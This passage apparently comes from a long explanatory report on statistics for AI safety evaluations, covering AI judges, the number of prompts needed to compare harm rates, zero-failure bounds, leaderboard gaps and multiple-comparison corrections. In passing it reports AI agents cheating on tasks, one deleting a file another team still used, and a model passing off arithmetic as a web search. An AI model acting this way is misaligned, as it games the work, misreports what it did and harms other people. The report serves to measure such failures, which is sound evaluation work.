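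One demonstration uses 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had scored the topics about equally (p = 0.47). A panel of six AI judges agreed substantially with those raters, but a test on the panel's raw scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). After prediction-powered inference corrected the scores using 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test gave a false positive 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

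The software's author, Ian Arawjo, recommends at least 30 human labels per model, drawn at random, and a judge adjusted only on separate data. With N_lab labels, N responses in total and a correlation ρ between human and judge scores, the corrected result is about as precise as one from

N_lab / ( 1 − ρ² (1 − N_lab / N) )

human labels. He suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers one below 0.2 not worth the trouble.

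By this formula, with 30 labels, 400 responses and ρ² of 0.4, the company's corrected harm rate would be about as precise as one estimated from 48 human labels. The correction would raise the standard error of A's rate from 0.85 percentage points to about 2.5. Rare harms make the problem worse, because a random sample of 30 responses from a model with a 3% harm rate has a 40% chance of containing no harmful ones. The evaluators would then learn nothing about how many harmful responses the judge misses.

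It would be more efficient for people to read all 40 responses that the judge flagged and a random sample of the other 1,160, then weight the sample to represent all the unflagged responses. But if they read 100 unflagged responses from each model and found nothing harmful, the judge could still be missing harm in nearly 3% of each model's unflagged responses. At a minute each, one person could read all 1,200 responses in 20 hours. A company with a test this small should probably do that and use the AI judge only for larger tests.

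### Which errors more prompts reduce

The errors in this section and the earlier ones call for different remedies.

| Source of error | Do more prompts of the same kind reduce it? | What else reduces or exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompts happened to be in the test | Yes | Paired comparisons |
| Random variation in answers and verdicts | Yes | Repeated answers and verdicts |
| Choice of judge and wording of its instructions | No | Several judges or wordings |
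| A judge's bias for or against one model's style | No | Human labels for each model |
| The rule for ambiguous responses | No | Results under each rule |
| Temperature and number of attempts | No | Matching the test to real use |
| Prompts unlike real requests | No | New kinds of prompts |

Messing makes a similar distinction. Averaging within one test design reduces the error from prompt choice and repeated runs, but the effects of temperature and scoring method shrink only if the evaluator averages over several designs. Otherwise the evaluator should report how much the result changes between designs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges adds an error term that collecting more prompts can't reduce.

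The size of that term depends on the question. For DeepSeek's harm rate in Zhang's experiment, the standard deviation across the 12 sets of instructions was about 9 points, four times the standard error from 400 prompts. For the difference between GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was about 2.4 points, almost the same as the unpaired standard error of 2.5. The claim that sampling error is the smaller problem is therefore much stronger for a model's absolute rate than for a comparison. Both errors matter for the comparison with 400 prompts, but using 4,000 would reduce the standard error to 0.8 points and leave the standard deviation across instructions at 2.4.

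The company's 4% limit on harm depends on an absolute rate, so it is especially sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge detected 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones, a model with a true harm rate of 3% would have a measured rate of 4.6%. A rule that compares B with A is less sensitive to these errors, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models' styles.

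The evaluators can check this without collecting new responses from A, B or C. They can rerun the judge on the existing 1,200 with several reasonable sets of instructions and see whether B still leads A. B leads by only four responses, so instructions that cleared four of A's twelve and none of B's eight would erase the lead.

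## How much sampling error there is in published safety comparisons

Even if the judge passes that check, 400 prompts are too few to show that B is safer than A. Many published comparisons have the same weakness. Most safety tests are large enough to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 2% one, but few can distinguish 3% from 2%, and the gaps between leading models are often about that size or smaller.

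### Prompts needed to tell two models apart

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses the standard formula for two models that answer the same N prompts. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, it is

N = 7.85 × ( V_A + V_B − 2ρ√(V_A V_B) ) / (p_A − p_B)², where V = p(1 − p) for each model.

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' failures, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. When ρ is zero, the formula gives the number of prompts per model if each model gets its own set.

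| True harm rates | Prompts per model, separate sets | Shared prompts, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% and 4% | 550 | 290 |
| 3% and 2% | 3,800 | 1,950 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | 2,470 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 24,900 |

If a harm is ten times rarer, detecting a halving of its rate takes about ten times as many prompts. Further improvements therefore become harder for developers to demonstrate as a system gets safer.

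Pairing helps, but its benefit is limited. When A fails on 3% of prompts and B fails on 2%, the correlation between their failures can't exceed 0.81, because A must fail on some prompts that B handles safely. The correlation reaches that limit when A fails on every prompt that B fails on. Even then, the company would need about 780 prompts for 80% power, so 400 could not have been enough.

### The power of eight public test suites

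Kaur calculated the power of eight widely used suites to distinguish a model with a 1% harm rate from one with a 0.5% rate. AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests. The XSTest prompts are harmless and measure over-refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The last column below is an approximation for models whose answers to the same prompts have a correlation of 0.5.

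| Suite | Prompts | Power, separate sets | Power, shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 23% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 30% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 36% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% | 83% |

None of the eight reaches 80% power on separate sets. At a harm rate of 8%, half of them do.

Kaur took only the size of each suite. The harm rates are assumed and are the same for every suite, and published estimates for leading models are sparse. The table therefore shows what a test of a given size can detect at a given harm rate, and a suite with harder prompts would produce more failures and have more power. Evaluators nearly always give every model the same prompts, so the last column is closer to what they could achieve. But a reader who has only two published percentages can't compare the models prompt by prompt.

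### What a test with no failures establishes

Often we only need to know whether one model's harm rate is low enough, which takes far less data than comparing two models. Eight failures in 400 give a 95% upper bound of about 3.6% on B's harm rate, but almost no evidence about whether B is safer than A.

The upper bound is easiest to calculate when the test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that all n responses are clean is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%, and it is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. No failures in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, and no failures in 2,100 gives 0.14%.

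Kaur also calculated how often a model with a given harm rate would get through a test without a single failure.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If a system's true failure rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of observing no failures below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are that large. If the rate is 0.1%, a suite needs about 3,000 prompts, which is more than any of the eight has.

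A test with no failures can be strong evidence of a low failure rate or almost none, depending on which rates are being compared. On 520 prompts, that result is about 14 times as probable if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%. For the rarest harms, Kaur thinks evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 prompts, and the worrying rate is below about 0.0014%, a test with no failures can't double the odds that the model has half that rate rather than the full rate.

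Skilled attackers can provide more evidence about a model's safety than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a red-team campaign, in which experts try to break a model, that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure would when distinguishing a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% one. A campaign that would succeed against 90% of both groups provides no evidence when it fails, so the attack success rate alone doesn't show how informative a test is. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the experts send, because they adapt each message to the last reply.

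Related prompts weaken a clean result too. Suppose the 520 prompts were 52 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. Dividing 520 by the design effect gives an effective sample size of about 274 prompts and a bound of 1.1%. Kaur treats that as a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, which draws each family's harm rate from a common distribution and gives a bound of 0.8%. If the prompts in a family always succeeded or failed together, the test would be equivalent to 52 independent prompts and the bound would be 5.6%.

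### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% interval fails when a test finds no failures, because its width is then zero. It also misses the true score too often in less extreme cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and counted how often each type of interval contained the true score. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies treating an average as normally distributed when the sample is large.) The usual 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely.

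When failures are rare, for example, a test that happens to draw too few of them gives an estimate that is too low. The standard error comes from that same estimate, so it is too small, and the interval is both too low and too narrow.

Bowyer and colleagues drew their true scores evenly from 0 to 100%, so most were far from zero. Harm rates are usually close to zero, and a few hundred prompts may not be enough to measure rates that low. If B's true harm rate were 2%, the usual interval from 400 prompts would contain it only about 90% of the time. The interval's reliability depends more on the number of failures than on the number of prompts, and B would probably have only about eight failures.

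For a single model on independent prompts, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For k failures in n prompts, the 95% Wilson interval is

( k + 1.92 ± 1.96 √( k(n − k)/n + 0.96 ) ) / ( n + 3.84 ).

In the same case, the Wilson interval would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. It changes B's interval from 0.6–3.4% to 1.0–3.9%, and A's from 1.3–4.7% to 1.7–5.2%. Both move upwards, so the usual interval made both models look safer than the data justify. The Bayesian interval with a flat prior takes the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution and gives almost the same interval for B. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

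To compare two models on a small test, an evaluator can draw a few thousand pairs of rates from the two Beta distributions and take the middle 95% of the differences. Test questions that are related to each other are harder to handle. In the simulations, even standard errors adjusted for clusters of related questions were too small when data were scarce, and only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage.

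### Which leaderboard gaps are large enough

Kotawala applies the sample-size formula to gaps between models on published leaderboards. A gap is "resolved" if the benchmark has at least as many questions as the formula requires for a gap of that size. This means the gap must be at least 2.8 standard errors, whereas statistical significance requires only 1.96, so a gap can be significant but unresolved. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense with 10,042 questions, two models differed by 0.46 points with a p-value of 0.049, but the test had only about half the questions needed to detect such a gap reliably.

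The main data are 40 comparisons, covering every pairing of five small open-weight models on four tests.

| Gap between the two models | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 |
| More than 15 points | 6 | 0 |

These are tests of ability, and their cut-offs do not carry over directly to safety, because scores near 60% vary much more from sample to sample than harm rates near 3%. Distinguishing a score of 62% from one of 60% takes about 9,300 questions per model, while distinguishing a harm rate of 4% from one of 2% takes about 1,100. A two-point gap is easier to establish when failures are rare, but developers of safe models often compare rates that differ by only a fraction of a point.

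Even a large test can fail to separate the top models on a leaderboard. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, has 12,032 questions, yet four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten were unresolved. When Kotawala allowed for the way questions cluster into 14 subjects, six were unresolved. The models in fourth and fifth place were 6.6 points apart, a gap that would take only 432 independent questions to resolve. Because the lead came largely from particular subjects, the required number rose to 13,621. A safety lead that comes from one or two hazard categories would be similarly fragile if a new test covered different hazards.

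None of the differences between the company's models and A meets this standard. Even C's six-point lead over A on over-refusal is only 2.6 standard errors, though its confidence interval excludes zero.

### Changes between models in system cards

To apply this check to a system card, a reader needs to know how many prompts the developer used. Kaur looked at nine public safety disclosures from leading developers and found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the disclosures gave the information about related prompts needed to calculate an effective sample size.

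We can still calculate from a published gap how many prompts would be needed to resolve it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compiles results from OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5 series, giving percentages but not the number of prompts. The tests use "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The numbers in the last column below assume separate, independent prompts for each model, and would usually be lower if the models shared prompts.

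| Category | Models | Unsafe responses | Prompts per model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 15.9%, 2.1% | 65 |
| Sexual content involving minors | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.9%, 8.7% | 115 |
| Violence | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 9.1%, 16.9% | 290 |
| Self-harm | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 4.7%, 1.3% | 390 |
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 2.1%, 2.9% | 6,000 |
| Harassment | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 19.0%, 21.0% | 6,300 |

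Almost any test would detect the improvement on hate between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and the deterioration on sexual content involving minors between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Detecting the changes in violent wrongdoing and harassment would take a test several times the size of any of the eight suites that Kaur examined. A reader who doesn't know the number of prompts should treat those two results as no detectable change.

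The prompt-injection comparisons for GPT-5.5 also differ in how well they are supported. Its resistance was 3.5 points lower than GPT-5.4's and 0.8 points lower than GPT-5.2's. The first gap would take about 240 attempts per model to resolve and the second about 7,800, so the larger gap is much better supported.

Error bars on a chart can also mislead. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that AI companies sometimes draw bars of one standard error either way, which are about half as wide as a 95% interval. If two models have equally long bars of this type that just touch, the gap between their scores is only 1.4 standard errors of the difference. If the models were equal and their errors independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time.

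Kaur proposes a standard reporting form for tests that find no failures. The form includes exact counts of trials and failures, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation within families and an upper bound on the harm rate. Developers already have most of this information when they finish a test, so publishing it would take little extra work.

### AILuminate grades

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry non-profit. The official test has 12,000 private prompts in each language, several times more than any of Kaur's eight suites. The prompts cover 12 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, privacy and self-harm.

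*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) grades a system mainly by comparing its share of violating responses with that of a reference system. "Very Good" means no more than half the reference rate, "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times the rate, "Fair" means from 1.5 to 3 times, and "Poor" means three times or more. "Excellent" requires no more than 0.1% violating responses, whatever the reference rate. The reference rate is the worse of the scores of the two best-scoring openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

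If the reference system gives violating responses to 2% of prompts, a system that barely earns "Very Good" does so for 1%, which is 120 violating responses against the reference system's 240. That gap is 6.4 standard errors if the prompts are independent, and 4.6 with a design effect of 1.9. "Very Good" and "Fair" systems are at least 2 percentage points apart, or about 11 standard errors. Sampling error is a minor concern when overall grades are that far apart.

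Systems with neighbouring grades can be much closer. With the same reference, a system at 2.8% would be "Good" and one at 3.2% would be "Fair", although they differ by only 1.8 standard errors. A buyer comparing neighbouring grades should therefore ask for the underlying percentages.

The grades for individual hazards are less certain. If the prompts are spread evenly, each category has about 1,000 prompts. A "Very Good" system at 1% would then have 10 violating responses in a category and the reference system would have 20, a difference of only 1.8 standard errors. An "Excellent" grade in one category would allow a single violating response. A system whose true rate was 0.3%, three times the limit, would have one or none about 20% of the time.

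Ghosh and colleagues name prompt sampling as one of three main sources of uncertainty but consider errors by the AI judge the largest. They warn that the error band around a result can span several grades, though the same judge also scores the reference system, which offsets part of the error.

### Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with each of 20 models' scores averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

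OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate (0.8%), and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest (62.8%). The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1% and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%.

Repeated runs of one scenario are related, so the scenarios are the clusters, and there are only 25 of them. Claude Fable 5.2 would average 4.1% if it cheated every time in one scenario and almost never in the others. If so, its score depends on whether Gray Swan happened to include that scenario.

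The table below shows the size of each gap in standard errors under two assumptions. In the cautious case, a model always or never cheats in a given scenario, so the effective sample size is 25. In the milder case, the five runs per scenario have a correlation of 0.3, so the effective sample size is about 57. Both cases treat the models' results as independent.

| Comparison | Gap, in points | Standard errors, cautious case | Standard errors, milder case |
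|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 7.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%) | 10.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Grok 4.7 (50.9%) | 32.3 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 11.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.0 | 6.3 | 9.5 |

The tracker clearly separates the models that cheat in about half of their runs from those that rarely cheat, but not GPT-6.2 Astra from Claude Fable 5.2, or Grok 4.7 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures are only a rough guide because the normal approximation is poor for rates this low and so few clusters.

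Results for each scenario would allow a better test, because all the models presumably faced the same 25 scenarios. A sign test counts the scenarios in which each model cheated more than the other. The difference reaches the 5% level if one model does worse in at least six scenarios and better in none. Gemini 4 Neon could meet that condition against GPT-6.2 Astra if its 8% came from occasional cheating in many scenarios, but not if it came from constant cheating in two.

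Gray Swan also runs large public competitions in which people try to break models. In the challenge of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. The rate of successful attempts ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The attempts aren't independent, because participants learn from each failure. But even if each participant had attacked only one model and counted as one observation, there would be about 170 observations per model, and the gap between those two models would still be 4.5 standard errors.

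*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% with ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest. Each set of instructions had about 500 runs, so the drop would be more than three standard errors even if runs on the same task had a correlation of 0.3.

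The study also reports that instructions against cheating made four of the models cheat more. Each model had only 23 runs per set of instructions, so one extra case of cheating moves its rate by more than 4 points. By the same sign test, a model's own result would be significant only if it started cheating on at least six tasks and stopped on none. Among 22 models, a few would probably show small increases by chance.

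More runs don't correct for cheating that a monitor misses, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the cheating rates in its comparison as lower bounds.

### Rarer failures and simulated deployment

Most of these tests use prompts written or selected to cause trouble. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. But finding no failures on these benchmarks doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary conversations.

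Williams and colleagues at OpenAI try to estimate that rate before release. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An AI judge checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. After release, they run the same judge on real traffic to see how accurate the forecasts were.

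For GPT-5.4, that later check covered about 700,000 samples of real traffic. Williams and colleagues calculated that this was enough to find any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least one in 35,000 replies. A misbehaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new kinds, the total chance of missing any of them would be below 5%. The calculation assumes that the audit notices every kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. The audit found no new kind in GPT-5.4's traffic.

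Samples this large are necessary because misbehaviour is rare in ordinary use. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of sexual content involving minors rose from 7.2 to 12.3 per 100,000 replies. Detecting a change of that size takes about 590,000 replies from each model. On the Challenging Prompts, the rate rose from 0.9% to 3.4%, which takes only about 520 prompts to detect. Difficult prompts make rare failures common enough to count in a small test, but the resulting rate is hundreds of times higher than what users experience.

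The difficult prompts are useful only if their results move in the same direction as behaviour in real use. Williams and colleagues checked this for 13 cases in which a rate in real traffic had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and the Challenging Prompts in seven. This comparison also rests on a small sample, because the two methods differed in only five cases. The simulation was right in all five, but if the methods were equally accurate, one of them would still win all five about 6% of the time. Three of the five cases concerned extremism, where the Challenging Prompts had produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change.

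The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, though they beat that assumption in most of the categories that changed substantially. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Sampling error can't explain a 21-fold difference. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as the way tools behave.

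Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the study also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these per model, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. A regulator could use the method for a rough check on a developer's claims, at least for ordinary chat.

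Even a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. They add that this would not help with dangers from a new model's new abilities, because conversations with older models may never involve those abilities.

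## When multiple comparisons and picking the best need a correction

The sample sizes in the previous section apply to one comparison between two models. The company's table allows nine comparisons, because three models form three pairs and the evaluators can compare each pair on three metrics. Two of the nine have p-values below 0.05. C has a lower over-refusal rate than A (p = 0.008), and B has a lower harm rate than C (p = 0.021). If the three models were identical and the metrics independent, at least one of the nine p-values would fall below 0.05 about 32% of the time.

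Whether the company should correct for this depends on what it wants to claim.

| Claim | Correction needed |
|---|---|
| C refuses fewer harmless requests than A (the only question asked) | None |
| These are the real differences among the nine | For nine comparisons |
| B is within tolerance on every metric | None for the number of metrics, because B must pass every test |
| B, which had the lowest harm rate, has a true rate of about 2% | For having picked the lowest |
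| B, the best of many versions its developer tried, is safer than C | For the versions nobody else saw |

### Choosing the set of comparisons

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With nine comparisons, the threshold is 0.0056, and neither of the company's two results falls below it.

The result can depend on which comparisons the company makes. If it only wants to compare each candidate with the incumbent, it has six comparisons and a threshold of 0.0083. C's lead over A on over-refusal is then significant, but so narrowly that a slightly different version of the test would make it nonsignificant. If the company treats each metric as a separate question, as in the rank intervals, C's lead is easily significant and B's lead over C on harm is still not significant.

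Statisticians use the word "family" for the set of comparisons that a correction covers. Anyone who chooses the family after seeing the results can often choose the conclusion too, so Kotawala declares two families before looking at any p-values. One contains only comparisons between models next to each other on the leaderboard, and the other contains every pair of models.

The family should also include comparisons that the evaluator made but didn't report. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied this rule to published scores for nine language models on the MMLU exam. The ranking shows eight gaps between neighbours but implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps were not significant, including the 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each of the three would have been significant if tested alone. Chandrahas had only the total scores, so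 a paired analysis of the individual answers might still find some of them significant.

Selective reporting of metrics causes the same problem. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent safety tests on two equally safe models and publishes only the significant improvements. The developer has a 40% chance of finding at least one to publish. A reader who sees one test with a p-value of 0.02 can't tell that there were 19 others.

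### What the corrections control

Bonferroni's correction works because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. This holds however the comparisons are related, but the correction is stricter than necessary when false positives tend to occur together. Holm's procedure is less strict and has the same guarantee, so there is little reason besides simplicity to prefer Bonferroni's.

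Shaffer's procedure also uses the logical relations between comparisons. If A and C truly differ on over-refusal, B can't equal both, so at most one of the two remaining equalities can be true. Once C's lead over A has passed, the procedure can therefore test each of the other two comparisons on that metric at the full 5%, whereas Holm's next threshold would be 2.5%. C's lead over B still narrowly fails, with a p-value of 0.059.

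Resampling methods, such as the Romano-Wolf procedure, estimate how strongly the comparisons are related:

1. The evaluator draws prompts at random with replacement, keeping every model's result on a prompt together.
2. For each pair of models, the evaluator subtracts the original difference from the new one, so that only sampling error remains, and divides by the standard error.
3. The evaluator records the largest of these values and repeats the process thousands of times.
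4. The 95th percentile of the recorded values is the threshold. After some comparisons pass, the evaluator recalculates it for the rest.

All these methods limit the family-wise error rate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

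i-th smallest p-value ≤ (i / m) × q,

where q is the accepted false discovery rate. That result and all those before it pass. With q at 5%, none of the company's nine comparisons passes. With q at 10%, the first two thresholds are 0.011 and 0.022, so both of the company's small p-values pass. Holm's procedure at 10% would pass only C's lead over A.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* compared the methods on simulated tests with 3 to 20 models. These are the results for pass-or-fail scores. A method "identified the best model" if it found that model significantly different from all the others.

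| Method | At least one false positive when all models were equal | Identified the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% |

The choice among the first four methods matters much less than the choice of family. Benjamini-Hochberg found the best model more often, but its 2.5% figure applies only when all the models are equal. When some differences are real, it can allow more false positives among the rest.

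The simulations support using Romano-Wolf for tests with at least 30 prompts and Shaffer's procedure for smaller ones. Shaffer's is also better if any model has fewer than five of the rarer outcome, because resampling then becomes unreliable. This exception will often apply to safety tests. B's eight harmful responses are enough for resampling, but if a model had only four, Shaffer's would be the better choice.

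*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends starting with a single test of whether any of the models differ. If they do, the evaluator compares all pairs with Tukey's test, or with Holm's or Bonferroni's correction if the prompts are clustered or some results are missing. In a simulation of four equal models on 400 shared questions, uncorrected tests of the six pairs gave at least one false positive 19% of the time, compared with 26% for six independent tests. Bonferroni's correction reduced the rate from 19% to 4%.

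On real exam answers from six small models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three did afterwards. One of those three narrowly missed significance in a second, equally defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

### The case against routine correction

A correction reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose model A's true harm rate is 3% and a new model's is 6%. With 400 separate prompts per model, an uncorrected test would detect the regression 54% of the time. Bonferroni's correction would lower that to 24% for nine comparisons and 8% for 100. A developer could therefore hide a regression by testing many other things at the same time, even things nobody was worried about.

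The alternative is to use more prompts. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons takes 2.11 times as many prompts to keep the same power. For the company's nine comparisons, the factor is about 1.7, so distinguishing 3% from 2% would take about 6,300 prompts per model instead of 3,800.

A missed regression usually does far more harm than a false alarm, so an evaluator might reasonably prefer to skip the correction for multiple comparisons and investigate every result with a p-value below 0.05.

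The usual reply is that people stop investigating if too many alarms are false. If the categories were independent, a developer that checks each new model for regressions in AILuminate's 12 hazard categories would get at least one false alarm about 46% of the time when nothing had changed. Benjamini-Hochberg is a sensible compromise for this kind of screening because it keeps most of the power and limits the share of wasted investigations.

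Alternatively, the developer can treat each uncorrected significant result as a reason to retest on new prompts, and report a difference only if the second test confirms it. If two models are equal on a metric, the chance that both tests show a significant difference in the same direction is 0.05 × 0.025, or about 0.13%. Across nine comparisons, the chance of this happening at least once is at most about 1.1%. The second test still needs enough prompts to detect a regression that matters.

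A correction can hide a regression only if someone treats "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. A non-inferiority gate does not allow this, so a company with such a gate needs Holm's procedure only if it wants to advertise that B or C is better than A.

### The winner's curse

Picking the model with the best score causes a different problem, because the score itself becomes biased. Suppose K models all have the same true harm rate, and the evaluator picks the one with the lowest measured rate. Each measured rate is the true rate plus a sampling error, so the winner is simply the model with the luckiest error. If the errors are roughly normal and have a correlation of ρ between models,

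expected lowest rate = true rate − κ × SE × √(1 − ρ),

where κ is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three models and 1.54 for ten. With a true rate of 3% and 400 prompts, the standard error is 0.85 points, so the lowest of ten independent rates averages 3.0 − 1.54 × 0.85, or about 1.7%.

| Equally safe models, true harm rate 3% | Average lowest rate, independent errors | Average lowest rate, correlation 0.5 |
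|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 27 | 1.3% | 1.8% |

(The exact figures are slightly higher because the counts of rare failures are skewed.) Using the same prompts for every model reduces the bias, since an easy set of prompts helps all of them and doesn't affect which one is chosen.

When the models really differ, the winner is partly good and partly lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement for independent errors as

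(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores across models and h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences. If ten models had true harm rates with an average of 3% and a standard deviation of 1 point, σ would be about 1.3 points and h² about 0.58. The winner would have an average measured rate of 1.0% and an average true rate of 1.8%. Picking the lowest score would still be the right choice, because it would on average lead to a model 1.2 points safer than a random one. But the company should not promise its customers a 1.0% harm rate.

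The bias can occur even with a single candidate if the company accepts it only when it scores better than the incumbent. Suppose a candidate is truly worse by one standard error of the difference. It will appear better 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured difference will favor it by 1.5 standard errors too much on average, or about 1.7 points on the company's harm test.

The most reliable remedy is to test the chosen model again on new prompts, because the new score wasn't used to choose it. The company could also split its 400 prompts in advance, using half to choose a model and half to estimate the winner's harm rate, but the choice and the estimate would both be less precise. Partial pooling also reduces the bias and requires no new data.

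### Adjusting a leaderboard's top score

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RULER, a method that estimates how much luck contributes to the score at each position on a leaderboard. RULER needs every model's result on every task.

1. From the N tasks, the analyst draws a smaller number m at random with replacement. The default is N to the power 0.9, which is 268 for a test of 500 tasks.
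2. The analyst ranks all the models on the drawn tasks and notes which one comes first.
3. The analyst subtracts that model's score on the full test from its score in the draw. The difference is the luck that put it first.
4. After thousands of draws, the analyst averages these differences and multiplies by √(m/N), because a smaller draw has more sampling error than the full test.
5. The analyst subtracts the result from the published top score, and repeats the calculation for second place, third place and so on.

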